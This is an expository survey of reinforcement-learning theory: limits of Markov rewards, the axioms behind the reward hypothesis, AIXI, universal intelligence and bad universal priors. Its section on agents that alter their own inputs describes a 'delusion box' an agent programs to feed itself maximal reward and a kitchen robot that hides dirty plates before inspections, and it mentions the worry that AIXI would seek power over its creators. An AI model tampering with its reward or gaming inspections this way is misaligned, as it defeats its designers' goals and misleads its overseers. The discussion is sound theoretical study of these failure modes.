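- **A ranking of policies.** Alice can distinguish excellent, passable and terrible behaviour, and can leave some pairs unranked.
- **A ranking of trajectories.** A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions of a fixed length. Alice might most want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps, and failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty.

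They proved that for each definition, some tasks have no suitable state-based reward. In one of their examples, with a few details added here, a robot alternates between rooms A and B, pressing button 1 or button 2 in each. It changes rooms whichever button it presses. Alice wants it to press different buttons in the two rooms, but she doesn't mind which button it presses in which room. Let a₁ be the total discounted reward from always pressing button 1 in room A, and define a₂, b₁ and b₂ in the same way.

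| Button in room A | Button in room B | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes | a₁ + b₂ |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | a₂ + b₁ |
| 1 | 1 | No | a₁ + b₁ |
| 2 | 2 | No | a₂ + b₂ |

The two acceptable totals add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher totals than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers Alice chooses.

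The problem disappears if the reward can depend on history. Alice can give the robot a reward of 1 each time it presses a different button from the one before. This also works for another of their examples, in which Bob can choose any direction across a grid but should then keep to it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that a state-based reward fails here because it makes any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies optimal too. If "always north" and "always east" are both optimal, so is zigzagging. Rewarding each move that matches the first one rules this out.

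Two other kinds of goal can't be stated as a reward, even one that depends on the whole history. The first is about what an agent would do in situations that never arise. Alice might want a guard who would refuse a bribe, but if nobody ever offers one, an honest guard and a corrupt one produce the same history and earn the same reward. The second requires the agent to act randomly. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which no state-based reward can make the only optimal policy. A history-based reward can't either, because the value of a random policy is an average of the values of the non-random policies it mixes, and at least one of those must be at least as good as the average.

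Abel and colleagues also found an efficient method that either produces a suitable state-based reward or proves that none exists. They applied it to randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

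"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward working in all of them. This result is more troubling for a general agent, because whoever designs the reward may need to know which environment the agent will be in before telling it what to do. The paper focuses on rewards that don't depend on history, partly because history-dependent rewards are hard to learn from.

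### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They treated a goal as a ranking of lotteries, where each lottery assigns probabilities to possible histories. The ranking doesn't depend on the environment, which only determines which lotteries an agent can bring about. They showed that a reward based on the latest step alone can represent the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms.

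| Axiom | Requirement | A preference that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Being unable to compare a just outcome with a merciful one |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into X and Y, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | Wanting as many deliveries as possible with at most a 1% chance of an accident |
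| Continuity | If Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y | Refusing to accept any extra risk of death for any benefit |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | Wanting different buttons in rooms A and B |

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They hold if and only if each history can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that better lotteries have higher expected utility. These four axioms are enough to define a reward that depends on history. At each step, Alice gives the agent a reward equal to the change in utility. If the latest step raises the utility of the history from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.3. The rewards always add up to the utility of the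 whole history.

The fifth axiom is the easiest to reject. Under it, an earlier step can weaken or remove a preference about what comes next, but never reverse it. In the two-room example, pressing button 1 in room A makes button 2 the better choice in room B, and pressing button 2 in room A makes it the worse one. Many ordinary goals involve reversals like this, including keeping a promise or not telling the same joke twice. Rejecting the axiom creates little difficulty, because the designer can let the reward depend on a record of the relevant past.

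Of the other four, completeness is the most doubtful as a description of what people want. Having no view about which of two options is better is different from being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two careers would choose whichever paid a dollar more, but many people torn between careers would still be torn. An agent has to act even in such cases, so its designer must supply a ranking that goes beyond her own preferences.

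Independence is more secure than apparent counterexamples make it look. Suppose a delivery firm will accept at most a 1% chance of an accident per day. Its fast route gives 10 deliveries with a 2% risk, and its slow route gives 6 with no risk, so it prefers the slow route. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the van goes out at all. Planning to take the fast route then gives 5 deliveries on average with a 1% risk, compared with 3 deliveries for the slow route, so the firm prefers the fast one. Bowling and colleagues gave a more abstract example of the same reversal. If the coin does send the van out, however, the firm faces its original choice and prefers the slow route again. Its goal is a poor counterexample to the axiom because it leads the firm to abandon its plan when nothing unexpected has happened.

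Bowling and colleagues excluded cases like the guard who would refuse a bribe by assuming that policies producing the same histories are equally good. This assumption is reasonable when an agent's job is to bring about results, but less so when someone cares about the agent's character, though a designer who thinks a bribe is even slightly possible can include it in the lottery.

### Several objectives and absolute priorities

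Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argued in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that intelligent agents pursue several objectives at once and should receive a separate reward for each. Silver and colleagues had suggested using weights to combine the objectives into one reward, but fixed weights rule out some compromises. Suppose a robot taxi has three plans. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and a compromise scores 4 for both. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4 overall and at least one of the other plans scores 5 or more, so no choice of weights selects the compromise, even if passengers want it.

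A single reward can still select the compromise. At the end of the trip, the designer can reward the taxi with the lower of its two scores, which is 4 for the compromise and 0 for each extreme. This reward depends on the whole trip, just as the reward in the two-room example depended on the previous button. The objection therefore applies to fixed weights but not to single rewards in general.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several state-based rewards together can capture any set of non-random policies. In the two-room example, one reward could count presses of button 1 and another presses of button 2, and a policy would be acceptable only if both totals were above zero. Bowling and colleagues replied that gaining this extra power always violates at least one of their axioms. An agent with several rewards still needs a rule for choosing between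 them, and if that rule satisfies the first four axioms, one utility function can replace it.

Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger argument about learning. If the taxi receives separate scores, it can learn to drive comfortably even while its passengers care mostly about speed, and can adapt quickly when their priorities change. With only a combined score, it can't tell how much each objective contributed. It could partly make up for this by learning from its observations, as Silver and colleagues expected agents to do, but it wouldn't know which observations might matter later. Vamplew and colleagues also warned that even if one reward were enough to produce AGI, maximizing it would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. These are reasons to design agents differently, but they don't show that some goals are impossible to express as a reward.

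Absolute priorities are harder to express. A passenger might want the safest trip possible and care about speed only to break ties. Vamplew and colleagues pointed out that no single number can represent such an ordering in general. Alexander developed this into a wider argument against real-valued rewards in *The Archimedean trap* (2020). A sequence of numbers that rises by at least some fixed amount at every step eventually passes any given number. Alexander imagined a robotic surgeon with an endless list of possible errors, each significantly worse than the one before but all significantly better than killing the patient. If every significant difference is worth at least 1 point, the penalties for the errors eventually exceed any finite penalty for death.

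The designer could keep the correct order by shrinking the differences between penalties, with 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on for the errors and 1 for death. But the surgeon would then treat the later errors as almost as bad as killing the patient, which matters whenever it has to weigh risks.

A designer could also replace an infinite penalty or reward with a very large one. Alexander gave a counterexample with two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and nothing on the others. An agent that valued the blue reward as infinite would keep pressing blue forever. If the designer replaces the infinite reward with 1,000,000, then after press 1,048,576 the agent must press blue another 1,048,576 times to earn the next million, and it would earn more by pressing red. She could make the blue rewards grow to keep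 pace, but only because she already knows that blue is the better choice.

The best reply is to defend continuity. A surgeon with an infinite penalty for death would always choose the treatment with the lowest risk of death, even if it lowered the risk by only one in a billion and left the patient in pain for decades. Hardly anyone wants this, and people accept small risks of death whenever they drive to a restaurant. Also, an agent with finitely many actions, observations and rewards has only finitely many possible histories within any fixed number of steps, so an endless list of outcomes can arise only if there is no time limit. Alexander's argument proves that real numbers can't represent some conceivable preferences, but his medical example doesn't show that people have them.

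### AIXI with a utility function

Ordinary AIXI maximizes expected reward under a universal prior. Wyeth and Hutter removed the reward signal. In their version, the designer assigns a utility to every possible history, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the same kind of prior. The environment needs to supply only observations. For example, the goal could be to win as many of the next 1,000 chess games as possible, and the agent would judge its success from the positions it saw.

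The utility function must satisfy one condition, called continuity, which differs from the axiom of the same name. As a history gets longer, the difference that later events can make to its utility must shrink towards zero. Discounted rewards satisfy this automatically. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent gets a reward only the first time it presses a button, and pressing at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t with no discounting. Waiting one more step always gives a larger reward, but waiting forever gives none. The condition also excludes goals that depend only on the infinite future, such as winning infinitely many games.

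The universal prior also complicates matters because it unavoidably includes programs that eventually stop producing output. The probabilities the agent assigns to its next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. This missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter proposed treating it instead as ignorance, so that anything might happen next, and considered an agent that assumes the worst.

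Whether stopping is treated as death or as ignorance can change what the agent does. In one example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 if the interaction continues, but half the time the environment's program stops before giving any reward. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. If stopping means death, always choosing action 2 has a value of only 2/3. If stopping means ignorance about what follows, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The value of always choosing action 2 then rises to 4/3, so even a pessimistic agent chooses it.

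If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations give the same values, since the worst future gives a reward of 0 forever and is worth the same as death. Treating the missing probability as ignorance can also make the values easier for a computer to approximate. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledged that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

### Agents that alter their own inputs

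This work came partly from a concern that AIXI would try to gain power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had identified a related problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* in 2011. They imagined an environment containing a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the rest of the world. The agent can program it to replace the agent's observations and rewards with anything the agent likes.

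An agent that receives a reward of 1 for each chess game it wins and 0 for each game it loses will average 0.7 per game if it wins 70% of its games. It can get the highest possible average without winning another game by programming the box that delivers its reward to give it 1 at every step. In the formal model, the box is part of the environment, so the agent has found an optimal policy, even though its designer wanted it to play good chess.

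An agent can gain reward without solving the problem even if it has no delusion box. The kitchen robot in *Reward is enough* earns reward for cleanliness, which people might judge by occasional inspection. Hiding the dirty plates in a cupboard before each inspection could earn the robot as much reward as washing them, perhaps with less effort.

Replacing the reward with a utility function doesn't solve the problem if the utility depends only on what the agent observes. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent with such a goal, given a box that could alter its observations, would program the box to show that it had reached the goal. An agent whose goal was to predict its observations accurately would use the box to make them trivially predictable. Of the four types of agent they compared, only a knowledge-seeking agent had no use for the box, because false observations would teach it nothing about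 the world. It would explore, but it wouldn't necessarily do the tasks people gave it.

A designer could instead define the goal in terms of the actual state of the world, such as the position on the chessboard. The agent would then have no reason to fake its observations, since doing so wouldn't change the board. But the designer would have to specify what counts as the chessboard in every environment the agent considers possible. Each environment is an arbitrary program, and two programs that produce the same observations may represent the board in completely different ways, or not at all.

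## Scoring an agent by its average over all computable environments

If every problem is an environment that gives rewards, we can grade an agent by averaging its results over all of them. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) proposed such an average as a definition of intelligence, and a year later Legg and Hutter developed it at length under the name universal intelligence. AIXI has the highest possible score, but the score depends on the choice of reference machine, which matters far more than Hutter first thought.

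### Legg and Hutter's measure

The universal intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

V(π, μ) is the policy's value in environment μ from the first step onwards, a number between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and each value is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)). No program on the reference machine can be the beginning of another, which guarantees that the weights add up to at most 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

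Strictly, the environments are numbered in a fixed list, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that prints μ's number. The size of the number would be a poor measure of complexity because, as Legg (2008) explained in *Machine Super Intelligence*, a huge number like 2^1000 takes fewer bits to describe than a typical 100-bit number.

Legg and Hutter considered only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so they needed no discount function and V is the expected total reward. Their 2006 paper addressed why this limit should apply to an environment that could be the whole universe. They argued that a universe contains no rewards for particular agents, and that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that reads the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. Later work on the measure mostly returned to discounting.

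The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not how difficult it is. An elaborate environment that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. Legg and Hutter chose complexity because they wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, even though it sometimes fails. In one of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who says yes gets the note. After a few rounds, any sensible player says yes every time, but the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the 13th note. A player too dim to see the pattern might say no at that point and survive. But a program for this game needs extra bits to describe the exception, so the game has less weight than the same game without a gun, and the sensible player has the higher average.

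The measure ranks simple agents much as one would expect. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no patterns. Deep Blue plays chess superbly, but if the rules of chess take 1,000 bits to describe, that skill adds at most 2^(−1000) to its score, and it misses trivial patterns in all other environments. It therefore ranks below a very basic learner, which records how much reward each action has brought after each observation and takes the best action 90% of the time. A learner that remembers two steps does better still, since it can master a game that gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one.

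Planning ahead also raises the score. Legg and Hutter described a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives 1/16 of the reward for sliding down, and climbing gives none. All rewards halve at each step to keep their sum below 1. If sliding at step k gives a reward of 2^(−k), an agent that always rests gets 1/16 in total, while one that alternately climbs and slides gets 1/3. An agent that looks only one reward ahead will rest, and one that looks two ahead will climb.

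They couldn't say how a person would rank, because much of the brain specializes in processing input from the human senses. They also left computing costs out of the score, arguing that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the measure for favouring agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's results in the remaining few almost completely determine its score. The figure of 100 is questionable, because there are so many complex environments that their combined weight may be noticeable even though each has a tiny weight. But some such cut-off must exist, because the weights have a finite sum. An agent could therefore fail at every problem above the cut-off and still score close to the maximum,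 which fits badly with the aim of solving arbitrary problems.

### From prediction to AIXI

AIXI grew out of work by Ray Solomonoff, who studied the prediction of binary sequences in the 1960s. Solomonoff imagined feeding random coin flips into a universal machine as its program. The prior probability of a string x is then the chance that the machine's output starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output starts with x

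Legg illustrated this with programs in the C language. One that prints 1s forever takes 28 characters, while one that prints the digits of π takes at least ten times as many. If each character takes 8 bits, every additional character makes a program 256 times less likely to occur by chance, so the string of 1s has a much higher prior probability. After seeing x, the predictor assigns a probability of M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1. Up to a constant factor, M equals a Bayesian mixture that weights each candidate by 2^(−K).

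This predictor learns quickly. Suppose a 30-bit program generates the sequence, and the predictor always guesses the more likely bit. Whenever it guesses wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight also predicted the wrong bit and drop out, so the total weight at least halves. The total can never fall below 2^(−30), the weight of the true program, so the predictor makes at most 30 mistakes, however long the sequence.

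Solomonoff proved a similar result for sequences that involve chance. The expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities add up to at most about 0.35 · K(μ) over the whole infinite sequence. If the true distribution μ has a complexity K(μ) of 100 bits, then on average the predictor's probabilities will be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 3,500 steps.

Prediction isn't enough for an agent whose actions change what happens next. Legg gave the example of a chess player, who must predict the opponent's moves but must also find moves that beat them. Hutter therefore made two changes to Solomonoff's method. The mixture, which he called ξ, now gives the probabilities of observations and rewards for any sequence of actions, and the agent uses these probabilities to plan. If e stands for an observation and its reward, the agent chooses its action at step t by calculating

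a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … (γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + …) · ξ(e_t, e_{t+1}, … | history, a_t, a_{t+1}, …)

This is expectimax with the mixture in place of the true environment. An agent that follows this rule is called AIXI, and no computer can carry out its calculation exactly.

AIXI maximizes Υ because a policy's score equals its value in a single environment, the mixture ξ. Suppose someone picks an environment at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and places the agent in it without saying which it is. The agent's expected reward is the weighted average of its values in all the environments, which is Υ. For the agent, this is equivalent to facing the mixture, so Υ(π) = V(π, ξ), and AIXI has the highest score because it is the optimal policy for the mixture.

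Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, called this property balanced Pareto optimality. No other policy can improve on AIXI in some environments without losing at least as much in others, once each gain and loss is multiplied by the environment's weight. If one environment has a weight of 0.25 and another 0.125, a policy that does 0.1 worse than AIXI in the first can do at most 0.2 better in the second, assuming it matches AIXI everywhere else. This is stronger than plain Pareto optimality, which uses no weights.

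At the time, Hutter wrote that there were strong arguments that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", and he expected a proof that no other general agent could learn significantly faster. He mentioned only in passing that AIXI depended "slightly" on the choice of universal Turing machine.

### What AIXI learns

AIXI provably learns to predict the results of its own actions. The proof is nearly the same as Solomonoff's, since the actions are extra information given to the predictor. But, as with the agent that always goes up, the guarantee doesn't cover actions AIXI never takes.

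Hutter gave two examples of how much harder acting is than predicting. In one, the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. Which action leads where depends on the environment. As in the choice between up and down, the agent must decide without evidence, but here a wrong choice leaves it with no later reward. No agent can avoid this risk, so Hutter didn't count it against AIXI in particular.

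The other example works like the needle functions that Everitt et al. studied. Exactly one action is correct, and it never changes, so an agent may have to try nearly all the candidates, whose number doubles with each bit needed to specify the action. An observer who watches someone repeatedly take the correct action, however, could soon predict it. The number of mistakes can therefore grow exponentially with an environment's complexity when the agent has to act, but only linearly when it just has to predict.

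Hutter suggested a more lenient standard that counts choosing hell as a single wrong decision instead of a lifetime of lost rewards. He expected AIXI's share of wrong decisions to fall to zero in every environment of practical relevance. Laurent Orseau later showed that AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environments, because of limits that apply to agents in general.

### How changing the machine can reverse a ranking

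The weights in Υ come from program lengths, which depend on the reference machine. Suppose only three environments matter, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 0.25, 0.125 and about 0.031. Agent A is perfect in the simplest environment and poor in the others, while agent B is more versatile. On a second machine, the first two program lengths are swapped.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Υ |
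|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of agent A | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | |
| Value of agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | |
| Program length, first machine | 2 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits | A 0.275, B 0.269 |
| Program length, second machine | 3 bits | 2 bits | 5 bits | A 0.175, B 0.319 |

A is slightly more intelligent than the other agent on the first machine and much less intelligent on the second, although neither agent has changed and the two machines differ by a single bit for two of the programs.

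The agreement between machines on Kolmogorov complexity rarely guarantees that an agent keeps its lead over a rival when the machine changes. If translating a program between two machines never adds more than c bits in either direction, each weight changes by a factor of at most 2^c. An agent is then sure to keep its lead only if its score is more than 2^(2c) times its rival's, which is four times for c = 1 and about a million times for c = 10. Such large gaps are rare because some simple environments give every agent the full reward regardless of what it does.

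In prediction, the same change of machine does little harm. If the new machine needs 10 more bits to express the true program, the predictor makes at most 10 more mistakes over the whole sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. For any short sequence and any continuation of it, there is a machine that predicts that continuation, but the predictions stop depending on the machine as the sequence grows.

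### The indifference prior and the dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that no similar guarantee holds for AIXI. It constructed universal priors that make AIXI behave terribly, even though each gives positive weight to every computable environment.

Their indifference prior is for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and, in the simplest case, two buttons. It comes from a machine that treats the first m bits of its program as a key and uses one bit at each step. If the bit is 0, the machine passes the agent's choice on to the rest of the program, and if the bit is 1, it swaps the buttons first. All 2^m keys have the same weight, so to the agent each button is equally likely to act as the left one or the right one, and earlier steps give it no information about the next bit.

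Every action therefore has the same expected reward until the agent's life ends, and every policy is optimal. AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The same construction works with more than two actions if the key shifts the agent's choice cyclically through the list of actions instead of swapping it.

This construction has limits. The key makes every program on the machine longer than m bits, and an agent's actions matter again if it lives longer than m steps. Leike and Hutter themselves called the machine unnatural. They also pointed out that prediction has a similar problem. If every program is longer than m bits, the usual guarantee allows a predictor to be wrong on all of the first m steps.

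The dogmatic prior is more worrying because it needs no fixed lifetime. It can make AIXI follow almost any policy a program can calculate, however foolish, as long as the policy continues to promise a little reward. The construction goes as follows:

1. Choose a computable policy π and a small number ε.
2. Start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ.
3. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever.
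4. Form a new mixture ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The new mixture is still universal, because every environment with positive weight in ξ also has positive weight in ξ′. As long as the agent follows π, everything it sees has the same probability under ν and ξ, so their relative weights stay at 1 to ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99% sure that any departure from π leads to hell.

Departing from π then has a value of at most 0.0099, since its value is 0 if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise. As long as the value of following π under ξ is more than 0.01, the agent's only optimal action is to follow it. Suppose π is to press the left button forever, which gives a reward of 0.02 at every step, while the right button would give 1. The agent never presses the right button. It learns to predict its reward of 0.02 perfectly, as the convergence theorem guarantees, but never discovers that pressing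 the right button would not lead to hell.

With such a prior, AIXI can fail at some of the simplest tasks. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it guesses correctly, and π guesses only every third bit correctly. A dogmatic AIXI will be right a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. In a row of slot machines, it can stay forever at any machine that sometimes pays. Leike and Hutter noted that the threat of hell doesn't work if the agent values only its next reward, because it then ignores all later rewards. In that case, AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction.

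Like AIXI, any Bayesian agent that assigns weights to environments that respond to its actions can fail in this way if someone is free to choose the weights. One exception is an agent that considers only finite Markov decision processes in which it can always recover from its mistakes, provided its effective horizon grows without limit.

### What happens to the scores

These priors also undermine universal intelligence as a measure. The lowest possible score on a given machine is above 0 because one of the environments is heaven, where every agent gets a reward of 1 at every step. The highest is below 1 because another environment is hell, where the reward is always 0. Getting the lowest score is as hard as getting the highest, since an agent that minimizes reward must solve the same problems as one that maximizes it. Leike and Hutter nonetheless proved that an AIXI can score arbitrarily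 close to the minimum.

They first chose a computable policy with a score close to the minimum, then used a dogmatic prior to make AIXI copy it. The policy's expected value may be tiny, but it is always positive, and only finitely many histories are possible within the steps that hold nearly all of the discount weight. They could therefore make ε smaller than the policy's expected value after each of these histories. The resulting AIXI copies the policy throughout those steps, so its score is almost as low. It would have the highest possible score on a measure that used its own prior.

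One can also keep AIXI the same and change the measure. Whatever AIXI's first action is, some environment gives zero reward forever after that action and maximum reward forever after any other. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999. No policy scores between these two numbers, so the measure tests little more than one arbitrary choice.

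At the other extreme, any computable policy can score almost as high as possible on some machine. The proof again uses a dogmatic prior, now as part of the measure itself. If AIXI would follow the policy under that prior, the policy scores nearly as high as AIXI, which gets the maximum score. Even a policy of doing nothing can therefore score almost as high as the most intelligent policy. For agents with a fixed lifetime, the indifference prior gives every policy exactly the maximum score.

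Another of their results holds even for an uncontroversial choice of machine. For any policy, there is a computable policy that uses a lookup table to get arbitrarily close to the same score. The table lists what the original policy would do after every history up to some number of steps, after which the agent repeats a single action forever. With geometric discounting and γ = 0.9, a table covering the first 44 steps comes within 0.01 of the original score. If the environment has two possible responses at each step, the table needs trillions of entries.

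Nobody could fill in such a table for AIXI, because AIXI is incomputable, but the table exists as a mathematical object and a program could store it. Ned Block and John Searle raised a similar objection to the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. They argued that a machine could pass by looking up its answers in an enormous table, without any real intelligence. Legg and Hutter replied to such arguments that only an agent's performance mattered to them, whatever happened inside it. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't help with a goal that requires learning, because an agent that stops responding to its environment after 44 steps can score almost as high as one that learns for as long as it runs.

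### Whether a better choice of machine would help

The obvious remedy is to use a natural machine. Legg and Hutter had already admitted in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) offers some support. It tested agents on environments sampled from a simple machine. The agents ranked in the expected order, and small changes to the machine didn't alter the overall results. But the tests used only one kind of machine, and the agents that can be run in them are far from AIXI.

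Defining "natural" exactly is harder. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another. This can be pictured as a random walk between machines, in which moves that require shorter translation programs are more likely. If the walk settled into fixed long-run probabilities, these would show which machines were most natural. But the attempt failed because no such probabilities exist.

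People can still recognize some machines as contrived, such as one that has no short programs or one that gives half its weight to punishing one particular deviation. Excluding these machines removes the known counterexamples, but it doesn't show that AIXI does well on the rest. On any ordinary machine, environments that punish some simple deviation have fairly short programs. So do environments that reward the same deviation, and the two might roughly cancel out. But if one program is even a few bits shorter, it easily outweighs the other.

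A more exact version of the idea accepts a machine only if short programs can translate between it and a standard machine in both directions. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on the lengths of these programs for their own bad machines, and those limits show how much such a rule would achieve.

| Prior | Bits needed to run the standard machine on the bad one | What the length in the other direction depends on |
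|---|---|---|
| Indifference | m, the agent's lifetime in steps | The complexity of the standard machine and of m |
| Dogmatic | log₂(1/ε), rounded up | The complexity of the standard machine, of the policy and of ε |

The rule works well against the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, since a lifetime of a million steps requires a million bits. It works badly against the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, translation in one direction takes only 7 bits, and a simple policy such as "always press left" adds few bits in the other. The rule does limit how bad the policy can be, because worse policies take more bits. Making AIXI follow a policy with an expected reward just over a quarter of the maximum takes 2 bits, while just over a millionth takes 20. But someone still has to choose the standard machine, so the problem of choosing a machine remains.

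*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests giving a predictor a large body of existing knowledge before it starts, so that the choice of machine hardly matters. This helps an acting agent only if the knowledge covers actions it would not have taken itself. A record of someone pressing the right button and surviving would refute the claim that the right button always leads to hell, but not the claim that it leads there from tomorrow onwards.

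Another restriction is to use a symmetric prior, under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. One way to build one is to give every environment a twin of equal weight that gives reward 1 − r wherever the original gives r. This prevents the rigged measure described above, because every environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell has an equally likely twin where the same action leads to heaven.

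It also weakens the dogmatic prior, but not enough. Suppose nearly all the weight is on two twin environments that give the same rewards for the left button. The right button leads to hell in one and heaven in the other, so pressing it is worth about 1/2 per step. An agent that has come to expect 0.4 per step from the left button would do better to try the right one. But an agent that expects 0.6 will stay with the left button forever, even if the right one would have given a reward of 1 per step.

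The remaining option is to accept the dependence. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, under which the best behavior is defined only once someone has chosen a machine. Hutter had mentioned a similar view in 2003. For a row of slot machines with unknown odds, theorists often assume at first that all odds are equally likely, and they call the policy with the highest expected reward optimal. They don't consider it a flaw that other starting assumptions would lead to other policies. AIXI is optimal in the same sense, relative to a given set of beliefs.

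This position is coherent, and the theorems about bad priors don't contradict it, since we should expect foolish beliefs to lead to foolish actions. But accepting it means giving up the claim that the measure is unbiased, which was its main attraction. A universal intelligence of 0.8 is meaningless unless the machine is specified. One agent ranks above another on every machine only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If agent B beats agent A in any environment, B will score higher on a machine that gives that environment nearly all the weight.

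## Optimality without weights: what no agent can achieve

Universal intelligence depends on the reference machine because it weights environments by program length. A standard applied to each environment separately would need no weights, and so no reference machine. But in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) thought that finding a definition of optimality that is both demanding and achievable was a bigger problem than proving an agent optimal.

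Leike ruled out the two most demanding definitions of optimality. No agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step in every environment, because some environments never give that reward. An agent also cannot follow the optimal policy from the first step in every environment, as the up/down example showed.

### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In a small class of environments, this criterion rules out some bad policies. Suppose the only possible environments are the Two Coins Game with fair coins and the same game with coins that land heads 80% of the time. Always guessing 0 is right 25% of the time with the fair coins and 4% with the biased ones. Always guessing 1 is right 50% and 32% of the time, so it is better than guessing 0 in both environments, and therefore better however likely each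 one is. Always guessing 2 is right 25% and 64% of the time, so it does worse than guessing 1 with the fair coins but better with the biased ones.

In 2002, Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that a Bayesian agent is Pareto optimal in any class of environments if it gives each one positive weight. No other agent can do at least as well in every environment and better in some, because its weighted average would then exceed the Bayesian agent's, which is already the highest. Hutter called Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an optimal agent but acknowledged that one could ask for more.

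Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. The argument is short:

1. Suppose a rival beats policy π in one environment and does at least as well in all the others.
2. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history that both could produce. Suppose they first do so at step 11, where π presses the left button and the rival presses the right one.
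3. Some environment repeats the observations and rewards of those first ten steps, whatever the agent does. It then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent presses left at step 11, and 0 forever if the agent presses anything else.
4. In this environment, both policies earn the same for ten steps, after which π earns 1 at every step and the rival earns 0. The rival therefore does worse than π here, which contradicts step 1.

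With γ = 0.9, π's value is 0.35 higher than the rival's in this environment. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store ten steps and one action. Leike extended the proof to policies that act at random. If π presses left with probability 0.6 and the rival does so with probability 0.5, π has the higher value in the same environment.

Always guessing 0 and pressing one button forever are therefore each Pareto optimal once the class includes an environment that rewards them. These special environments have only a few hidden states, so Pareto optimality is just as uninformative for partially observed Markov decision processes with finitely many states.

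### The self-optimizing property

Hutter's 2002 paper also compared an agent with the best policy for each environment instead of with its rivals. A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if its value approaches the best possible value in every environment in the class. In one version, value is the average reward over a lifetime of m steps, and it must approach the best as m grows. In the other, value is discounted, and it must approach the best as the agent gets older.

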